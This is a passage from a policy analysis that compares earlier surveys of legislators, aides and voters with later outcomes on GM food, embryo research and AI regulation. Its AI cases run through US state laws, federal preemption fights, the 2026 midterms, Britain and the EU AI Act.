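The BSE case suggests that surveys about AI oversight can become outdated. A scandal in a different industry turned weak doubts about GM food into a policy that governments still apply a quarter of a century later. A comparable failure by a regulator of medicines or aircraft could change what legislators will accept on AI, and no earlier survey would have predicted the change.

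But public opinion alone didn't produce Europe's rules. Gaskell and colleagues found that in 2005 Canadians viewed GM food much as Europeans did. Canada never made GM labels compulsory, and it joined the United States and Argentina in a successful World Trade Organization complaint against Europe's halt on GM approvals. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003) attributes the gap between European and American rules largely to how well the interest groups on each side could organize.

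The trade ruling didn't end national bans. A 2015 directive let EU governments restrict GM crops on their own territory, and 17 of the 28 did. Ichim reports that by 2018 only Spain and Portugal still grew any. Both had been among the three most supportive countries in 1996 and 1999, so the old surveys were a good guide here. Differences in pests may also have mattered, because the only GM crop available was corn protected against insects that are a bigger problem in some countries than in others.

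### Gene-edited plants

Gene editing changes a plant's existing genes and doesn't necessarily add any from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants must go through the same approvals as GM plants. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament undid much of that ruling. EUbusiness' *EU final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* describes two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced (NGT-1) will face roughly the same rules as ordinary plants once authorities verify their status. The rest (NGT-2) stay under stricter controls. NGT-1 seeds will carry a label, but food made from the plants won't need one. Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for new genomic techniques regulation* reports that attempts to amend or reject the text did not win enough votes.

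There seems to be no EU-wide poll on this law. The closest evidence is a 2010 Eurobarometer question about a hypothetical product. Ichim reports that 55% supported apples modified only with genes from the same or a closely related species, compared with 33% for apples with genes from elsewhere. The law makes a similar distinction 16 years later. In Norway, which is outside the EU, a survey of 2,016 people found that 68% favored gene editing for purposes such as cutting pesticide use.

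These opinions are weakly held. Britain's environment department cited a YouGov poll in which 57% found gene editing acceptable, but GMWatch's *Defra caught hiding poll data* points out that 52% had never heard of it and only about 1.5% felt very well informed. GMWatch campaigns against the technology, but the numbers come from YouGov's own tables. On older GM crops, a witness told UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee that a 2013 poll split about 40% to 40% and that GM did not appear in Ipsos MORI's monthly list of public concerns. Few voters held a firm view either way, which is why ministers could halt GM crops in 1998 and legislators could relax the rules on gene editing.

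### Labels on the American ballot

American polls on GM food labels looked as decisive as any on AI. In a 2013 New York Times poll, 93% of respondents wanted GM food labeled. A University of Vermont article contrasted that result with the vote that year in Washington State, one of four states where voters rejected labels.

| Ballot measure | Voted yes | Raised or spent against it | Ratio of opponents' money to supporters' |
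|---|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 37 (2012) | 48.6% | $46 million | About 5 to 1 |
| Washington, Initiative 522 (2013) | 48.9% | $22 million | About 3 to 1 |
| Oregon, Measure 92 (2014) | 49.97% | Over $20 million | About 3 to 1 |
| Colorado, Proposition 105 (2014) | About 35% | Over $15 million | Over 18 to 1 |

California's final count comes from *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012). The figures on campaign money come from WGBH's *California Rejects Labeling of Genetically Modified Food* (2012) and *Colorado, Oregon Reject GMO Labeling* (2014), the convenience store trade association NACS, and WholeFoods Magazine. In Oregon, about 800 votes out of 1.5 million separated the two sides after a recount, according to the Cornucopia Institute's *Biotech and Agribusinesses Spending Heavily to Defeat State GMO Food Labeling Votes* (2015). Most of the opponents' money came from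 food manufacturers and seed companies such as Monsanto and DuPont Pioneer.

Support for GMO labeling seems to have fallen in two stages. Center for Food Safety's *Oregon's GMO Labeling Initiative Didn't Pass* reports that early polls on each measure showed 60–70% ready to vote yes, already some 25 points below the national figure for labels in general. The campaigns then cut support by roughly another 15 points in the three close states. The Center, which campaigned for labels, blames the advertising and says many "no" voters wanted them. The results could also mean that people who like labels in principle changed their minds once they heard about exemptions and higher grocery prices.

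Support fell during the campaign by about as much as in the Swiss climate referendums and somewhat less than in Washington State's carbon votes. The first stage matters just as much for AI, because a measure whose support is inferred from polls about "regulation" in general might not start its campaign with a majority.

### Vermont's law and the federal one

Voters elsewhere had rejected compulsory labels for genetically modified food, but Vermont's legislature approved them in 2014, by 114 to 30 in the House and 28 to 2 in the Senate, with effect from July 2016. Food and biotechnology groups sued to stop the law. Several national manufacturers prepared to label their products everywhere because separate packaging for a state of about 650,000 people was impractical.

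The industry had wanted Congress to step in for years. In 2013 NACS reported that the food manufacturers' association would seek a federal solution to a "50-state patchwork" of rules. The tactic of using a higher level of government to override lower ones was older still. Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Legislatures Continue to Be Active in Addressing Challenges* (2006) found that in 2005 bills to stop counties and towns from restricting GM crops were among the most common biotechnology bills in state legislatures.

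Congress overrode state laws on labeling GM food on its second attempt. In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have overridden those laws and left labels voluntary, but a similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016, by 48 votes to 49 on a motion that needed 60. A second version kept the override and added a compulsory national standard, which let companies disclose GM ingredients through words, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. It passed the Senate by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117 in July 2016, just after Vermont's labeling law took effect.

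Policy matched majority opinion in the simple sense that Americans wanted labels and got a federal law requiring disclosure. But most shoppers learn nothing from a code on a package, and Vermont's plain wording disappeared. The 93% figure could not have predicted the timing or the content of the law. Congress acted because one state's binding rule gave companies a reason to accept a weak national requirement in exchange for ending a stronger state one. The polls mattered mainly because they made a purely voluntary system hard to defend in the Senate. Supporters of state AI laws face a similar bargain in the debate over preemption.

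### Surveys of officials and the votes that followed

Officials' views on biotechnology are even less well documented than their views on AI. Taylor, Tick and Sherman (2004) searched the literature for *Tending the Fields*, a report on state oversight of GM crops, and found very little earlier work. They sent a survey to about 440 officials, farmers, scientists, companies and campaigners and received 78 replies, only about 18 of them from state employees. The "policymakers" in a Malaysian survey, *Stakeholders' Attitude to Genetically Modified Foods and Medicine*, reported low familiarity with GM soybeans, but most of them were academics or researchers.

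In May 2008, shortly before the House of Commons voted on a bill about embryo research and fertility treatment, the Guardian surveyed 109 British MPs on the bill's most disputed clauses. Their answers can be compared with the votes. Progress Educational Trust's *UK MPs debate new fertilisation and embryology laws* reports the answers, and *Embryo experiments 2008 votes*, by the Christian Institute, which opposed the clauses, records the results of the votes.

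| What the clause allowed | MPs surveyed, for and against | MPs voting, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Research on embryos that are part human and part animal | 63 to 26 (71% for) | 335 to 176 (66% for) |
| "Saviour siblings", babies whose parents choose an embryo that can supply tissue for a sick child | 56 to 21 (73%) | 342 to 163 (68%) |
| Fertility treatment without considering a child's need for a father | 56 to 26 (68%) | 294 to 219 (57%) |

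The survey correctly predicted the winning side each time and overstated support by five points on each of the first two clauses and 11 on the third. Chance can explain the smaller errors in a sample this size, but all three were in the same direction, so supporters may have been more willing to respond. Undecided MPs may also have leaned against the clauses. On saviour siblings, 32 of the 109 were undecided.

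Conditions for a forecast were unusually good because the questions matched the clauses, the vote was days away, and Prime Minister Gordon Brown had given Labour MPs a free vote, so party managers did not tell them how to vote. None of the AI surveys has all three advantages. Polls of the public would have helped less, because the two sides disagreed about what they showed. Edward Leigh, who proposed banning hybrid embryos, told the House that 67% of the public opposed them, while the philosopher Julian Baggini wrote that week that polls repeatedly found majority approval for embryo research.

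In February 2015 MPs had another free vote, on mitochondrial donation. The technique replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with a donor's, so that a woman can avoid passing on a serious disease. The child inherits a tiny amount of DNA from the donor, and opponents spoke of "three-parent" babies. Six months earlier, ComRes had polled 2,058 British adults for CARE, a Christian charity opposed to the change. The Christian Institute's *Under 20% back three-parent GM babies, poll finds* reports that 18% supported it, 46% opposed it and 35% didn't know. The UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015) records that MPs approved the change by 382 to 128.

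The wording explains part of the mismatch, since ComRes had asked about creating "3-parent" children. CARE's *New Polling Raises Public Safety Concerns About Three Parent Children Proposals* (2014) reports an earlier poll for the same charity, in which women opposed the treatment only narrowly, by 36% to 31%, when the question described it as a way to avoid mitochondrial disease. MPs also had much more information than the public did. A debate transcript on Parallel Parliament (2015) lists three expert reports on safety between 2011 and 2014, an ethical review in 2012 and two public consultations.

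MPs could also leave each case to a regulator they knew. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority had licensed fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991, and it would decide which clinics could offer the treatment and to whom. An AI bill in Britain would start without that advantage, because few MPs in 2023 trusted the existing regulators to handle AI.

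## How AI laws compare with the surveys that preceded them

No survey about AI has met the conditions that let the Guardian forecast the embryo research votes in 2008. But by December 2026 governments had passed, vetoed, delayed or shelved enough AI measures to compare the outcomes with what legislators, aides and voters had told pollsters. Their answers could be right about the direction of policy (whether a government moves toward what respondents said they wanted), its timing, or its content (the duties a law imposes and who enforces them).

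### Early laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

Jacobson and colleagues paired their survey of state legislators with case studies of AI regulation. They identified 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022, most of which promoted the technology, set up a study group or built government expertise. Six created new rules, and the researchers traced five through hearings, debates and votes. They left out the sixth, an Alabama law, because they couldn't get enough of its records.

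The survey began in December 2021, after four of the five laws had passed. For those four, the comparison tests only whether legislators behaved as their colleagues' later answers would suggest. The comparison also includes only bills that passed, so it leaves out bills that party conflict killed.

Idaho's 2019 bill covered pretrial risk assessment tools, software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original text required proof that the tools were free of bias. In committee, one representative denied that racial bias existed, and a lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys called the danger theoretical compared with the unfairness of cash bail. Chaney, the Republican sponsor, then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight a tool gave each factor. The bill narrowly passed the committee. Legislators then removed the requirement to prove the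 tools were unbiased, but kept a rule opening the tools' documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

That fits the survey, in which Democrats and Republicans shared a general concern about AI's risks but disagreed over its use in policing. The questionnaire didn't cover the bill's main lobbyist, the head of the bail insurers' trade group, who helped draft and amend it. Republicans in Idaho were regulating the software partly on behalf of bail insurers, who lose business when courts use it to release defendants without bail.

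In the same year, Illinois required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. The House labor committee approved the bill without debate, and it passed with votes from both parties. A 2021 amendment required employers that rely only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment had no penalty, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Some objected to the burden on small businesses, but the amendment was barely stricter than the original law, so the subject of race probably mattered too.

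A 2021 Colorado law required insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The vote followed party lines, as the survey would suggest, since Republicans in the survey gave far more weight than Democrats to the views of companies.

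The survey was a poor predictor of Republican votes on the only law in the group that came after it. In 2022 Colorado paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools and set interim rules for its use. Only 38% of Republican legislators in the survey wanted formal regulation, and only 18% thought the risks of predictive policing outweighed its benefits. Yet some Republicans voted for the bill, including vocal opponents of the insurance law.

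Jacobson and colleagues explain the difference partly by who testified. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor, and the only two opponents were a security industry group and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The state's association of police chiefs also encouraged a pause. Including schools in the bill helped separate it from the usual argument about crime. A legislator answering a questionnaire in 2021 could not have known who would take each side or that the bill would include schools.

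### Votes in other states

Four case studies are too few to show whether the pattern was general. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, counted 181 AI bills in state legislatures between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 became law. They also analyzed 3,003 legislators' votes on AI bills, separating consumer protection bills from the rest, which mostly promoted economic development.

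On consumer protection, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a comparable Republican. There was no clear gap between the parties on the other bills.

The survey therefore got the direction of the party divide right but suggested more Republican opposition than appeared in floor votes. Leaders seldom schedule bills they expect to fail, and sponsors soften the text beforehand, as Idaho's did. The 38% of Republicans who wanted formal regulation were asked about it in principle, while the 84% comes from votes on bills that had already been through this process.

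Party conflict was also growing. Parinandi and colleagues measured how differently Democrats and Republicans voted on each bill, and compared AI bills with all others. Early AI votes divided the parties less than the average vote did, but by 2022 they divided them more. That same year, legislators were telling Jacobson and colleagues that they agreed on most broad questions about AI. Only 32 roll calls were available for the vote comparison, so the yearly averages are rough.

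States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. The researchers suggest that legislators feared appearing to embrace a technology that voters blame for lost jobs. But the study period includes 2020, when the pandemic raised unemployment and cut many legislative sessions short, which could produce the same pattern. States with Democratic-controlled governments were more likely to adopt AI laws, though the evidence for this was weaker. None of the surveys of officials asked whether a recession would change their priorities.

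### California and New York

In 2024, polls found between 59% and 70% support for California's SB 1047, apart from a Chamber of Commerce poll with a loaded question. Both chambers of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The polls were probably right about public opinion, but the decision was Newsom's, and nearly half of Californians had said that a representative's support for the bill wouldn't affect their vote.

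A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits the outside audits and the new oversight board in SB 1047. Polls had given some reason to expect the board to be dropped, since the idea of a new state regulator was much less popular than the safety measures themselves, but no reason to expect the same of audits, which were popular. The companies' objections better explain both omissions.

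New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI developers, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and reduced the maximum fines. AI Law Tracker, a website that follows state legislation, lists the law's effective date as January 1, 2027.

Both governors were Democrats facing Democratic legislatures. Surveys that divide officials by party would have led one to expect little trouble for these bills, but none of those surveys included governors. A governor answers for the whole state's economy and negotiates directly with its largest employers, which may explain why the resistance came from the governors.

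Illinois required audits less than a year after California dropped them. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). It is the enacted law closest to the invented audit bill. In the survey of early 2022, 45% of state legislators said they would support required risk assessments, which looked promising but fell short of a majority.

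### Colorado's retreat

Colorado enacted the broadest state AI law in 2024. It covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, and required companies to assess the impact of these systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the law in 2025. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), a weaker law replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it had taken effect, and compliance with the new law is due from January 1, 2027.

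The new law requires companies to tell consumers when they use AI for such decisions and to let them correct inaccurate information. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) reported that the original law would have made Colorado the country's toughest AI regulator.

The replacement was far less divisive than the insurance law of 2021. Two Senate committees approved it 5–0 and 7–0, and the House passed it 57–6, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026). Democrats held 43 of the 65 House seats, so at least 14 of the 22 Republicans must have voted yes.

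Colorado's agreement on notice rules is the clearest support for the idea that weak rules are what both parties can accept. In the 2021–22 survey, 53% of Republican legislators preferred oversight without formal regulation, and notice is about the mildest kind of rule. Jacobson and colleagues predicted agreement on light rules followed by a fight over stronger ones. Colorado instead passed the strong law first, and the agreement came when legislators gave most of it up.

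Even the weaker law is not secure. Enforcement was on hold because Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the earlier law in April, according to Mills (2026), *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. In October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked the attorney general to reconsider the proposed rules, partly because companies would have little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

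According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, the same legislature shelved three bills to limit government surveillance, including one on data from license plate readers. AI in policing was one of the most partisan subjects in the 2021–22 survey. But Democrats controlled both chambers, so some of them must have been unwilling to advance these bills.

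### The attempt to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, a compromise to shorten the ban collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

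That margin is a misleading measure of opinion. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it once it was clear the ban would lose. Snyder and Groseclose treated lopsided votes as a sign of members' sincere preferences, but here members who had lost the argument joined the winners, so the tally understates support for preemption.

Later surveys of congressional aides were more informative. In November 2025, only 25% of the aides surveyed, and 38% of the Republican aides, thought Congress would override state AI rules in 2026. Congress had not done so by early December 2026, although Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House wanted an override.

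In December 2025, President Trump tried another route, an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with rules it considered too burdensome. The order can't cancel a state law, which takes a court or Congress, and Illinois enacted its audit law seven months later. Only 3% of the aides in a Capitol Pulse survey chose executive orders as their preferred source of AI rules, but surveys of Congress are little help in predicting what a president will do after Congress refuses.

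### Federal bills in December 2026

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, which the sponsors wanted in order to avoid differing state rules. Trahan has since rewritten the bill, and it now competes with two others. Hashim and colleagues compared all three:

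| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it would control advanced models | Who would test them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | A regulator could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Developers would need approval before each release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Binding safety standards, developer liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

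The three proposals match the survey results in some respects. All three provide for testing by someone outside the company, and 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to do the testing. All three also leave stronger state laws in place, which is similar to the combination of federal and state rules that 57% of congressional aides preferred.

The bills also all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and surveys found the parties furthest apart on whether to create a new regulator. Maloy is the only Republican who formally backs any of the bills. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, was still talking with Trahan in early December but had not signed on to the new version. Republican aides had been as open as Democratic ones to a mix of federal and state rules, so their answers poorly predicted how many Republican members would formally back a bill that allows such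 a mix.

Unless Congress passes these proposals before it adjourns in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after passage. In April 2026, 11% of senior aides expected a federal AI framework before January 2027, so the majority were right about the timing.

### The midterm elections

In the November elections, voters could act on the opinions they had given pollsters, and they did so most directly on data centers. Local voters decided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). A month earlier, 56% of voters in a national Reuters/Ipsos poll had supported limits on building data centers. Unlike support for food labels or carbon taxes, this support held up well enough to win nearly every vote. These measures probably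 appeared mostly where opposition was already strong, so the results don't show how the rest of the country would vote.

It is harder to say what voters decided about AI safety. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, Gage reports. But voters could call several issues a major factor, and the question combined local data centers with the behavior of AI models. When voters were asked to name the most important issue, the economy led. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credited the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, which fits the ranking better.

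Campaign spending is another test, because AI companies and their critics both spent heavily. Super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A second tracker, which Gage uses, puts the total at $72.3 million.

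| Network | Aim | Main donors | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Anthropic | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 of their targets lost |

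By Gage's count, groups favoring stronger AI rules outspent those favoring lighter ones, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. In the fights over food labels, industry had spent three to 18 times as much as its opponents. Spending on AI may not follow that pattern because the industry is divided, with one leading company paying for the campaign to regulate it. But Gage's count may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a finding by The Intercept that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

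These results are weak evidence of how persuasive the money was. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. Leading the Future also avoided risk. By The Intercept's count, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) connects the groups' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

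The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result can't count as a vote against regulation. Other legislators may still see it as a warning about the political risk of sponsoring an AI law. But Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

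The new Congress makes federal oversight more feasible than any survey of the old one suggested. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might finish with 56 senators and 261 representatives, in which case they would need four Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster. Hashim expected a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027 and thought Trump might sign it.

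The main uncertainty is whether Trump would sign a bill. He still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). With the numbers Hashim projected, overriding a veto would take about 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, but by early December only one Republican had publicly backed any of the three federal proposals.

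Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party can't wait until the 2028 election to deliver guardrails. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, agree with polls that voters dislike unchecked AI, but expect Democrats to divide over what to do because many different kinds of Democrats won. Surveys showed little sign of such a split because they usually report Democrats as a single group.

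### Britain without an AI bill

The British government had not produced an AI bill by December 2026, even though MPs distrusted existing regulators in 2023, Labour had promised binding rules at the election, and the public supported a stronger AI Safety Institute.

Ministers prefer to seek agreement on international principles first. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has put forward a bill on superintelligence without the government's sponsorship. Such private member's bills depend on the small amount of Commons time that ministers don't control. ControlAI's signatories come from several parties but are too few to force the government to act.

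The 2023 poll recorded MPs' complaint, but not the remedy they wanted or whether they would vote against their own ministers to get it. Ministers' statements would have predicted policy better than polls of MPs or the public, because the Conservative decision in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators has remained in place through two changes of prime minister and a change of governing party.

### The European Union's delayed duties

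The European Union has gone furthest in turning support for regulation into law. In hearings in 2021, members of the European Parliament broadly favored government regulation and human oversight of high-risk systems. The Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the governments in the Council approved it that May.

The hearings were a reasonable guide to the law's direction, though the Commission had already proposed it. They were no guide to one of its most important parts, the chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Parliament and the Council added this chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had sorted AI by the risk of each use (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Legislators could hardly have told researchers in 2021 how they wanted to regulate products that few of them had seen.

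The EU then postponed much of what it had passed. In June 2026 the Parliament adopted a package of amendments, and the Council gave final approval on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and the last high-risk deadline is in August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties for those uses did not change, and that the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule.

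Supporters said the package would simplify the rules and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. Companies that must comply in 2027 have a strong incentive to ask for another extension.

The expert panel that Ojanen and colleagues questioned in 2024 came closer to anticipating this trouble than the hearings did, since most panelists wanted more money and staff for enforcement. But their advice could not have predicted the date of the delay.

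### Surveys and outcomes compared

Surveys predicted timing best when pollsters asked for a forecast, as they did with congressional aides. Questions about what people wanted better predicted the direction of policy, though the result could come years later. In the table, "not tested" means that the question or the order of events doesn't allow a fair judgment.

| Survey finding | Outcome by early December 2026 | Direction | Timing | Content |
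|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22: Democrats 29 points likelier than Republicans to want formal regulation | Republicans 16 points less likely to vote for consumer-protection AI bills, 2019–22 | Right, but the gap was smaller in votes | Not tested | Partly: disclosure rules won both parties' votes |
| State legislators, 2021–22: few Republicans worried about AI in policing | Some Colorado Republicans backed limits on facial recognition in 2022 | Wrong | Not tested | Wrong |
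| State legislators, 2021–22: 53% of Republicans preferred oversight without formal regulation | Colorado replaced its 2024 law with notice and correction rules, 57–6 in the House | Right | No | Right |
| Californians, 2024: 62% supported SB 1047 in the jointly written poll | Veto in 2024; SB 53 in 2025 | Right, a year late | No | Partly: audits disappeared, and so did the less popular regulator |
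| Congressional aides, November 2025: 25% expected preemption in 2026 | No federal preemption law; executive order instead | Right | Right | Not tested |
| Congressional aides, April 2026: 11% expected a federal framework before January 2027 | Three proposals, no law | Right | Right | Not tested |
| Congressional aides, early 2026: 57% wanted a mix of federal and state rules | All three federal proposals leave stronger state laws in place | Right so far | Not tested | Right so far |
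| American voters, October 2026: 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules | Voluntary White House pact, no federal statute | Not yet | No | Partly: outside audits came through the pact |
| American voters, October 2026: 56% supported limits on data centers | Industry lost 40 of 41 local measures | Right | Right | Right |
| British MPs, 2023: 6% thought existing regulators had the skills | No AI bill; existing regulators still in charge | Wrong | No | Not tested |
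| Members of the European Parliament, 2021: broad support for regulation and human oversight | AI Act adopted in 2024; main high-risk duties delayed to December 2027 | Right | No | Partly: the chapter on general-purpose models came later |
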